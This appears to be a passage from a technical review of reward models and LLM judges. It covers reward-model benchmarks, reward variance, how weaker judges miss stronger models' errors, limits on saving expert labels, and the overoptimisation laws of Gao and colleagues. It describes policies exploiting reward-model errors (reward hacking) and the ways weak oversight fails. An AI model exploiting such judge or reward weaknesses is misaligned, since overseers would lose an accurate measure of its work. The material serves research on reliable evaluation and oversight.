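Overall, scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations had a correlation of 0.77 with the users' ratings. Scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation, perhaps partly because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that all did well on it. With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95. The policy was also trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers, so it had little opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors.

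### Reward models from the policy's own lineage

Malik and colleagues tested training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the policy keeps writing new answers as it trains. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests of skill. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1. The table gives six of the 17 results.

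| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

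The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet it barely improved the policy. Another reward model scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but raised the policy's score by 6.1 points. The results differed because of lineage, the series of models from which a model descends. Reward models built from Tulu models worked well for a Tulu policy, even if they came from a later stage of Tulu's training, but those built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu, did not.

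Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data did worse than those whose data covered the prompts used in PPO. Among the nine reward models with matching lineage and prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark was therefore useful for ruling out very bad reward models but not for picking the best of the decent ones. The other benchmarks had the same problem.

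Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. A judge smaller than the policy can't fully follow this advice, because it can't start from the policy itself. It could start from a smaller model in the same family, but every model in the PPO experiment had 8B parameters, so the experiment does not show whether that would be close enough. Whether the two models are related may also matter less with other training methods. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the 7B InternLM2 reward model improved a policy from the unrelated Llama family.

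### Similar accuracy, different policies

Lineage can't explain every failed prediction. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They paired each model, as the gold judge, with each of the other nine as an imperfect substitute, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the substitute's accuracy with the improvement in a policy trained on it, measured as a share of the improvement that training directly on the gold judge would bring.

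The reward models' ranking by accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and at 0.61 with those of PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different ones.

Wen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy would relate to gains in true quality if each score were the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. Under that assumption, each extra point of score would bring half a point of true quality at 75% accuracy and about 0.9 points at 90%. The actual reward models did not all fit this pattern. As selection became stronger, true quality hardly fell with one gold judge, but with another it fell for nearly every substitute reward model, even at similar accuracy. Random noise makes selection less effective, but a policy can exploit a systematic error, such as a preference for long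 answers.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers a particular policy is likely to write. For one prompt, reward variance is the average squared difference between each answer's score and the average score, with likelier answers counting more.

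Reward variance matters because of how policy-gradient methods such as PPO work. In the simplest case, a policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible answer, and a higher logit makes the answer more probable. If the policy writes answer y with probability p(y), and the average score is V, then a training step changes the logit by an amount proportional to

p(y) × (r(y) − V)

Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If all the scores are close to the average, these likelihoods change little.

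Suppose a policy writes each of four answers, A to D, with a probability of 25%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1 under three reward models.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Probability of A after one step | Gain in average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3, −0.3, −0.9 | 6 of 6 | 0.45 | 30.9% | 0.112 |
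| 0.09, 0.03, −0.03, −0.09 | 6 of 6 | 0.0045 | 25.6% | 0.011 |
| 0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.9 | 5 of 6 | 0.45 | 30.9% | 0.090 |

The first two reward models rank the answers in the same order, but the second improves the policy only a tenth as fast as the first. The third puts B and C in the wrong order, yet it improves the policy eight times as fast as the second.

Multiplying all of the second model's scores by ten would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues first put every reward model on the same scale. Variance can still be low after that, because a reward model may use most of its range to separate terrible answers from acceptable ones, leaving little to separate the answers that a good policy produces.

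Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that, for a simplified policy like the one in the example, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because only the order of the scores affects which answer is chosen.

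The theory was tested by training a 2.8B policy, with an existing reward model as the gold judge. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth reward model kept the gold judge's exact ranking but compressed its scores. A seventh run used the gold judge itself for comparison.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
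|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison includes the compressed judge, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, one imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than the gold judge did. With longer training, the imperfect models' gains levelled off sooner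 than the gold judge's and could reverse.

Of the five reward models, the one trained on other models' answers was the most accurate on such answers, so a typical benchmark would have ranked it first. But on the answers it would have to score during training, it was the least accurate, and its scores had the lowest variance.

High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough by itself. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, a 2B model's scores varied most for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most. True quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model of the four depended on the policy, so low variance may be one reason why reward models from another lineage failed in the PPO experiment.

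The popular algorithm GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their spread. This would make the first two reward models in the example equivalent, but it also enlarges any noise in the scores. If each score contains a random error of about 0.1, that error is much smaller than the first model's typical spread of 0.67 but larger than the second model's 0.067. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates grows as a prompt's reward variance shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model.

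A small reward model is at particular risk of being unable to tell which of two good answers from a larger policy is better. When it can't, it will presumably either score them almost equally, which slows training, or separate them by a spurious feature, which sends training in the wrong direction.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also weights every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same policy-gradient formula to work out which errors matter.

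Two kinds of reward model error are usually harmless. The first is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. Confusing a bad answer with a terrible one therefore does little harm, although wrongly giving the best answer a low score does matter. The second is a wrong score for an answer y that the policy hardly ever writes (p(y) is close to zero), which has almost no effect on training.

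A scoring error can help the policy learn if it gives a mediocre answer a low score. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer (true quality 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time and a bad one (−1) the rest of the time. With accurate scores, the average is −0.44. Each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the excellent one. The mediocre answer's logit grows about 26 times faster, and the policy can get stuck on that answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer's logit grows.

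A reward model's most harmful error is to score a bad answer above the best one, since the policy will then learn to write the bad answer. A bad answer with a middling score can also cause harm if the policy already writes it often, because training may stall at that answer.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying either could leave the policy satisfying only the easier one. Rewarding it only for satisfying both sometimes taught it both, though not with every pair of constraints. Under that scheme, a policy that never satisfies both by chance gets no reward to learn from.

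A modified accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies of 1B to 3B parameters, this measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory uses a simplified policy and a single prompt, while a real training run has many other sources of variation.

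### What to measure when the policy is larger than the judge

A developer should first test the reward model on the policy's own answers to the prompts planned for training. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, accuracy on pairs of a top answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results, while accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted best-of-n results. A judge that easily rejects a larger policy's worst answers may still be unable to recognise its best, and PPO depends more on recognising the best. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two also improved the prediction slightly, from 0.64 to between 0.67 and 0.69 for PPO, depending on the measure.

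Results should be broken down by subject. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted users' ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. A small judge is likely to be weakest in subjects that require a lot of knowledge. If the product has to suit individual users, the test should also measure whether the judge can account for their needs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's particular needs. The best judge chose correctly at most 75.9% of the time in any of the three subject areas, and the 20B InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7B one in all three.

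The spread of scores needs to be compared with their noise. One way to measure the noise is to reword an answer without changing its substance and see how much its score changes. If rewording changes the score as much as a real difference in quality does, the reward model gives the policy little useful information, and dividing the scores by their spread will make the problem worse.

For generative judges, the written reasons are worth checking too. In *R-Align* (2026), judges' accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained, while a measure that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.95. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also found that the judge with the best static accuracy was not necessarily the best to train against.

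None of these measurements replaces a short training run whose results are scored by people or by a stronger judge not used in the training. The measurements also need repeating as the policy improves, because changes in its answers alter the reward model's accuracy and variance. Above all, they require correct labels for the policy's best answers. Programs can supply these labels for maths and code, but other tasks need a person who can find the policy's errors. A judge weaker than the policy can take over only part of that person's work.

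## Whether a weaker judge can spot a stronger model's errors

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A judge can make that check without knowing how to find factors, no matter how capable the model that found them was. Code with unit tests is similar, since running a program on a test input is much easier than writing it. But the tests only cover inputs that someone thought of, so a wrong program can still pass them all.

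A long argument is harder to check. If it divides a problem into cases and leaves one out, the judge usually has to work out the cases independently to notice, and doing that is a large part of solving the problem.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge missing a model's error. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the correct answer is 26/36. GPT-4o overlooked the second case and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted this answer and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd.

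The same judge also read an answer from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. That answer listed every case correctly, then contradicted itself by counting some odd sums as even, and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge rejected it and worked out the correct 26/36. The judge could therefore solve the problem, but didn't do so when given an answer that looked sound.

Judges have trouble noticing omissions. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, by deleting steps from chains of reasoning and asking the judges to score how complete the reasoning was. All three gave scores that were too high. When only a few steps were missing, DeepSeek-V3.1's scores barely correlated with how much had been deleted.

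### Fifteen models judging one another

A judge that accepts or rejects answers has a true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and a true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge can have high overall accuracy despite a poor true negative rate. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, although its true negative rate is zero. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.5 for this judge, the same as for guessing.

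Zhou and colleagues measured both rates for GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2B to 72B parameters, with each model judging answers from all 15. They used 2,347 maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the judges then judged eight of those answers, half of them correct where possible. The judges had the problem but no reference solution, and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

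Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which could have distorted the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated true negative rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so that the judges read strong and weak models' mistakes on the same problems.

The judges' true positive rate, the share of correct answers they accepted, was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as the answering model got stronger. Their true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, fell substantially. When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths solutions, it rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong ones but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subjects. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys may explain a little of the fall, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be correct if it came from a strong model.

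In this example, the model that missed the errors, Qwen2.5-72B, had more than twice as many parameters as the model that made them, Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3-32B is newer and better at maths. On one set of difficult problems, it succeeded in about 60% of attempts, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B.

The trend also held for a 235B judge and for two other ways of prompting, one with an instruction to solve the problem first. The 8B and 32B Qwen3 judges in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, also caught fewer errors from stronger models.

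### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Weak models make more mistakes that a judge can spot just by reading than strong ones do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as the answering model got stronger. A strong model's wrong answer more often has one early mistake from which the rest follows correctly, as in GPT-4o's answer about the primes.

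Subtle errors are also harder to catch outside maths. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that one judge's detection rate on a set of made-up claims fell from 71% to 42% when the errors were subtle. Its detection rate on contradictions in documents fell from 91% to 32% when the contradiction replaced an existing sentence instead of being added as a new one.

A strong model's explanations don't necessarily make up for this. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that, across seven models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose substantially with model size and further training. But the models' explanations became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and in some cases less useful, particularly when the answer was wrong.

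Judges also reject correct answers. They often solve the problem themselves and compare solutions, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer of 1/3. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. This explains why true positive rates were lower on harder problems, but not why judges missed more errors from stronger models. True negative rates had no consistent relationship with difficulty, except that the two judges that reasoned at length caught more errors on easier problems.

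On multiple-choice questions, a judge that compares a model's answer with its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer, so its true positive rate is 0. If wrong choices are random, it will accept half of the wrong answers because they match its own, so its true negative rate is 0.5. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25, while chance is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on the hardest language-reasoning questions.

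If the judge and the answering model share a misconception, the judge's own solution will seem to confirm the error. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a case where a frontier model praised a bug in interval-handling code, while a smaller, cheaper model did not. When each judge attempted the task three times, the smaller one succeeded every time. The frontier model succeeded once and made variants of the same mistake in its other two attempts. Three attempts are very few, but the test cost pennies and used checks that the judges had never seen. A developer could run a similar test before choosing a judge.

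### How much a stronger judge helps

Across all problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at judging answers. The relationship was strongest for problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, which the 15 models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65. On hard questions in the other two subjects, balanced accuracy barely rose with the judge's ability.

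Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging hard problems reliably requires more ability than any of the models they tested had. If so, the plateau applies only to those models, which date from 2024 and 2025, and a much stronger judge could still do well.

Being able to solve a problem isn't always enough to judge answers to it well. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both answered correctly almost every time, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1.

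Judges can miss errors even when they are given the correct answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges trivia questions with reference answers, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched. Most judges accepted a similar number of correct answers, but the weaker ones rejected far fewer wrong answers. A weak judge's leniency therefore isn't only due to a lack of knowledge.

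### What missed errors do to the accepted answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.95. The table shows what the judge would accept at the two true negative rates measured for Qwen2.5-72B. The other figures are illustrative.

| | True negative rate 0.68 | True negative rate 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 570 | 570 |
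| Wrong answers accepted | 128 | 332 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 63% |

Without a judge, 60% of the answers would be correct. The better judge raises this by 22 percentage points and the worse one by only 3.

If each accepted answer earned a reward of 1 and each rejected answer 0, a correct answer would earn 0.95 on average from either judge. A wrong answer would earn 0.32 from the better judge and 0.83 from the worse one. The average advantage of being correct would therefore fall from 0.63 with the better judge to 0.12 with the worse one, about a fifth as much. A judge that misses errors could also reward a model for a claim it does not believe, which would affect its honesty.

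The experiments with real answers showed the same effect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers to 181 moderately easy maths problems. Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's before filtering, but only 2.5 points higher among the answers GPT-4o accepted. The smaller model gained more because GPT-4o caught more of its errors.

When the strongest models wrote the answers, even GPT-4o's filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well, but only because neither judge helped much.

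### Judging olympiad proofs

The maths problems in *Variation in Verification* have a final answer that a program can compare with a key. A proof has to be correct at every step, which makes it a better test of the missed-case problem. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 recent problems from olympiads and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, and a solution as correct only if every step was correct. By this standard, 42 of the 200 solutions were correct.

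The researchers then asked 29 models to mark each step. The table shows how often eight of them accepted the correct solutions and rejected the wrong ones. A judge rejects a solution if it marks any step as wrong. The last column comes from a separate test in which the judge had to name the first wrong step.

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Wrong solutions where it named the first error |
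|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.91 | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.58 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.16 | 1% |

The weakest judges accepted almost every answer, which agrees with the earlier results. How easily errors were caught also depended on which model wrote the answer. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest of the three at solving the problems.

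Size was again a poor predictor of how well a model caught errors. The 20B gpt-oss model caught more than twice as many wrong solutions as Qwen2.5-72B, and even the 8B Qwen3 model did much better than the 72B one. The two smaller models reason at length before giving a verdict, which appears to explain much of the difference. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B at low and high reasoning effort and scored it by the harmonic mean of its two rates for individual steps. The score rose from 0.60 at low effort to 0.71 at high effort. A majority vote among up to 16 low-effort verdicts brought no meaningful improvement.

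Encouragingly, gpt-oss-20B caught 77% of wrong solutions written by larger, stronger models, but it identified the first error in only 40% of them. Solutions average about nine steps, so a judge has several chances to reject an incorrect one for the wrong reason. Such mistakes would matter if a developer used the judge's comments to correct the policy.

Some of the errors judges missed were omitted cases. In one proof, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and handled only one. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input. A 36B judge from ByteDance accepted both steps.

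Pandit and colleagues also present evidence that checking is easier than producing. They had each of the three answering models mark its own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model had written correctly with the share it marked correctly, and the second was nearly always higher. However, a judge that marked every step as correct would get the same figure for both. For the second share to be higher, a model only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it rejects. Claude Sonnet 4 could do this while missing more than half of all wrong steps. The comparison therefore gives only weak support for relying on a judge less capable than the answering model.

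### How many expert labels a weak judge can save

A judge that misses many errors might still help measure how good a new model is. Experts could check a small sample of answers, find out how far off the judge is, and correct its verdicts on a much larger set. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

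Prediction-powered inference is the standard correction. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a very large set of answers. Experts check a random 500 of them and find that 61% are correct, while the judge accepted 92% of the same 500. The judge overrates the model by 31 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 90 − 31 = 59%. This is 2 points below the experts' 61% because the sample looked slightly better to the judge than the whole set did. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

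The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). With unlimited verdicts, the refined method reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction ρ². Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates are right on average, can do better. Their proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precise such estimates can be.

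In the example with 600 correct answers out of 1,000, ρ² is 0.45 for the judge with a true negative rate of 0.68 and 0.04 for the judge with a rate of 0.17. A developer would need about 550 expert labels with the first judge, or 960 with the second, to match the precision of 1,000 expert labels alone.

The second half of the proof shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is right about the model's answers no more often than the model is right about the questions. Matching the model's accuracy is a low standard, because a judge can do it by accepting every answer unread. If the model is right 90% of the time, that judge is also right 90% of the time, but it catches none of the errors.

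A judge that only meets this standard can still be useful if it makes the right kind of mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a judge classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The most informative judge with this accuracy rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Every answer it accepts is correct, but so are half of the answers it rejects.

We can measure the uncertainty about an answer by its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Before the verdict, each answer has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, the accepted answers have zero variance and the rejected fifth have 0.25 each, so the average is 0.05. The verdicts have removed 44% of the variance, so ρ² is 0.44. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, ρ² would be 0.495. It approaches 0.5 as both become perfect, but never exceeds it. The full proof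 covers every combination of the model's accuracy and the judge's two rates that meets the condition.

Real judges usually save less than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the maximum saving for several models on the knowledge test MMLU, the chat benchmark MT-Bench, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The saving stayed below half, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving somewhat, but it was still below half when a 405B Llama model judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

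### Why a weak judge can rank better models lower

Without expert labels, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and marks other models against its own answers. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 15 more. The judge marks these extra correct answers as wrong. It marks the models' remaining errors as correct, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

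This complete reversal can happen only when each question has two possible answers and the models are right whenever the judge is. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, to grade ten leading models. The models' ranking changed considerably but did not reverse.

Weak judges can rank models well when reference answers and large differences between the models make the task easier. In the trivia experiment by Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B had the reference answers and judged nine models ranging from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 Turbo. It often disagreed with people about individual answers, but ranked the models almost exactly as people did.

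### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at the task. A less capable judge can still be more accurate than the model if checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with factorisation. Dorner and colleagues extended the result to such cases. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises from 50% to 75%, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 95%. These are upper limits, and the actual saving may be much smaller.

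The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. Sampling each subject separately may help if the judge is stronger than the model in some subjects. But when GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model, the possible reduction in expert labels was below half in all 57 MMLU subjects.

The result applies to estimating a model's average score, so it limits how cheaply a developer can test a policy or a reward model. It doesn't show how much a policy can learn from an imperfect judge, because training depends on which answers score higher, not on an accurate average.

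Finally, the theorem assumes that the developer doesn't know the judge's error rates in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to include information about these rates in the estimate, which could in principle save more labels. But the rates must be accurate for the model being tested, and they change as models improve. Suppose a developer measures a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.68 on an older model, then uses them for a newer one whose errors the judge catches only 17% of the time. If the true positive rate is unchanged and 60% of the new model's answers are correct, the judge will accept 90% of all the answers. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives an estimate of 92% correct.

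## How reward-model size changes the result of training

Training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Early on, these are mostly better answers. As training continues, more of the high scores come from answers that the reward model overrates. The result is overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward (the score from the reward model used in training) keeps rising while true quality falls.

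Best-of-n sampling shows the process on a small scale. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 answers from a 1.2B policy to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12M reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the 6B gold judge then scored that answer.

| Number of answers | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
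| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

When choosing among ten answers to a riddle, the small reward model picked the right one, a sponge. Among 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it had badly overrated. The gold score later recovered, so the scores for a single riddle are uneven. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly to a peak and then falls.

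### The laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

To measure the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and trained reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on 90,000 of the gold judge's labels. They used each reward model to select answers with best-of-n or to train the policy with PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 0.8 means that the average answer has improved by 0.8 standard deviations.

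Let d be the square root of the KL distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce the score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later test up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

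The coefficient b falls by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters. The coefficient a also changes smoothly with size for best-of-n, but a single value fits every size for reinforcement learning. Under the reinforcement learning formula, small and large reward models therefore produce equally good policies at a distance of 1 nat, and the smaller model produces worse ones beyond that.

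For best-of-n, the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). The table uses illustrative values, with a fixed at 0.8 and two values of b, to show how much b matters.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Gold score, b = 0.2 | Gold score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 | −0.42 |

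With b at 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8, at 4 nats or about 147 answers. Doubling b moves the peak to 1 nat, or about 6 answers, and halves the best gold score. With 147 answers to choose from, the worse reward model, which has the higher b, picks answers no better than the policy's first attempt. With only two answers, the two reward models look almost the same, so a test with so few answers would not reveal the difference.

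In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, so a small change in b moves the peak a long way. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.4, the score peaks at 1.09 after 7.4 nats of KL divergence. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to 28 nats and raises it to 1.59.

These distances aren't comparable between the two methods because PPO moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

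### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, as in the calculation by Wen and colleagues, and both average zero, an answer's expected true quality is

proxy score × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

This always rises with the proxy score, so noise can shrink the gain from training but can't turn it into a loss.

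Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but the policy may eventually write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. If they are right, b falls with size because larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

In this experiment, the KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond keeping the policy closer to its starting point. At any given distance from that point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

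They also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training. If the run is split into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the example with b at 0.4, two stages would raise the score at 7.4 nats from 1.09 to 1.84. The gain is proportional to b, so a small reward model should benefit most from retraining. They did not test these predictions.

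*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduces the basic effects of reward-model size and data outside OpenAI's models, using the open Pythia models and a different gold judge. In the best-of-n tests, the researchers had to make 25% of the labels noisy to see overoptimisation clearly, because they could not sample enough answers to reach it otherwise.

### How preference data limits safe training

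More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation in the 2022 experiment, once a reward model had been trained on more than about 2,000 of them. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect. They suspected that reward models that predict held-out labels equally well are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could make up for a small reward model by collecting more labels.

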